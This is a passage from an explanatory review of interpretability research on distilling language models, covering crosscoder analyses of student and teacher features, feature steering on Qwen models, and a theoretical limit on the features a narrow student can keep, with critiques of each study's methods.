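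Setting these features to a fixed high value in the Qwen3 4B base model corrected 36% of its wrong answers on OpenBookQA, a science test, and 21% to 38% on the other four tests. In Qwen2.5 7B, it corrected 12.5% to 55.6%. Shi and colleagues conclude that the base models had the knowledge but didn't use it.

However, the test included only questions that the base model got wrong. OpenBookQA questions have four options, so a model that switched at random to one of the other three would correct a third of its mistakes. The main tables don't report the effect of strengthening random features, or how many correct answers the intervention changed to wrong ones. Disturbing the model's choices could explain most of the results, though it is less likely to explain the 55.6% on SciQ.

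### What a crosscoder could miss

A feature that the crosscoder doesn't represent can't show up as new. In the warm-up experiments, the crosscoder explained about 76% of the variance in the students' activations. In the three earlier settings it explained 81–82% for the students and about 76% for the 7B teachers.

On-policy distillation changed the Qwen3 student's activations by about 11% of their length, or about 1% of their squared length. The unexplained 24% is around 20 times as large as this whole change, so a new feature could easily lie within it.

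Yu and colleagues point out that the crosscoder reconstructed the warmed-up student as well as the base student, although it was not trained on the warmed-up one. This is evidence against a large new component in the warmed-up student, but a small one would hardly affect the reconstruction figure.

The part of a model's activations that a crosscoder can't reconstruct can also matter a great deal for behaviour. Minder and colleagues fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model, then replaced either the reconstructed part or the unexplained part with the chat model's version. Over the first nine tokens of an answer, replacing the reconstructed part closed 78% of the difference in predictions, and replacing the unexplained part closed far less. Over whole answers, replacing the reconstructed part closed only 59%, and replacing the unexplained part closed slightly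 more. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens, so most of their reasoning may happen in the later parts of an answer, which crosscoders capture least well.

Crosscoder training also favours shared features, because a feature that all three models use reduces the error in all of them, while one that only the teacher uses reduces it in one. With about 50 features active per token, the dictionary may leave out many of the teacher's rarer features. The 42 and 30 features that Yu and colleagues found are therefore probably an undercount of the features that the 7B models have and the student lacks.

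Finally, a crosscoder trained on one layer doesn't show what later layers do with a feature. As with the backtracking direction in the previous section, a student could learn to use an old feature in a new way without this kind of crosscoder detecting it.

### Whether students come to resemble their teachers

Other studies have compared students with their teachers without using SAEs, and the results differ between images and text. Kang and Kim (2026), in *What Do Students Learn?*, grouped the main directions in image classifiers' activations into common features. Small networks distilled from a larger one shared 170 features with their teachers, while the same small networks trained without a teacher shared 96. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, compared which inputs each model represents as similar. Distilled image classifiers resembled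 their teachers more than those trained without a teacher did, especially when training data was limited, but distilled language models often resembled their teachers less.

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, found that student language models resembled their teachers modestly more after distillation. They measured how combinations of words in a prompt affect the probability of the right answer. Before distillation, student and teacher shared about 20–22% of the most influential combinations, and afterwards they shared 21–32%. The undistilled students had not trained on the instruction data at all, so some of the increase could come from the data rather than the teacher.

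Even a student that imitates its teacher well may be too narrow to hold all of its features. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, tried to calculate the limit. Their theory is that a student of hidden size d can represent at most

d × 1 ÷ (s × ln(1/s))

features, where s is the share of features active on a typical token. They trained an SAE on Pythia 410M and counted 28,665 working features, with s at about 0.0076. This gives room for about 27 features per dimension, so a student with a hidden size of 128 could keep 3,446 features and would lose the other 25,219, or 88%.

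Sarkar and Deka then distilled Pythia 410M into students with five hidden sizes. The narrower students matched the teacher less closely, with a final KL divergence of 1.32 at a hidden size of 128 and 0.59 at 1,024, the teacher's own size. The theory fitted this pattern well after they scaled its predictions and added a constant, although five points are fairly easy to fit with two adjustable numbers.

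The limit itself is much less certain. The SAE had only 32,768 features, so the count of 28,665 could not have been much higher, and a larger dictionary would probably have implied a larger loss. The students also trained on only about 490 million tokens, which is very little for models of up to 405 million parameters. Even the student as wide as its teacher was far from matching it, so the final scores may partly reflect short training.

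Sarkar and Deka didn't check which features the narrow students had lost. They trained probes for six broad concepts, such as whether a text is in French or about medicine, and these worked almost as well on the narrowest student as on the teacher. If the calculation is roughly right, a small student can keep nearly every broad concept while losing thousands of specific ones, and tests of broad concepts would not reveal the loss.
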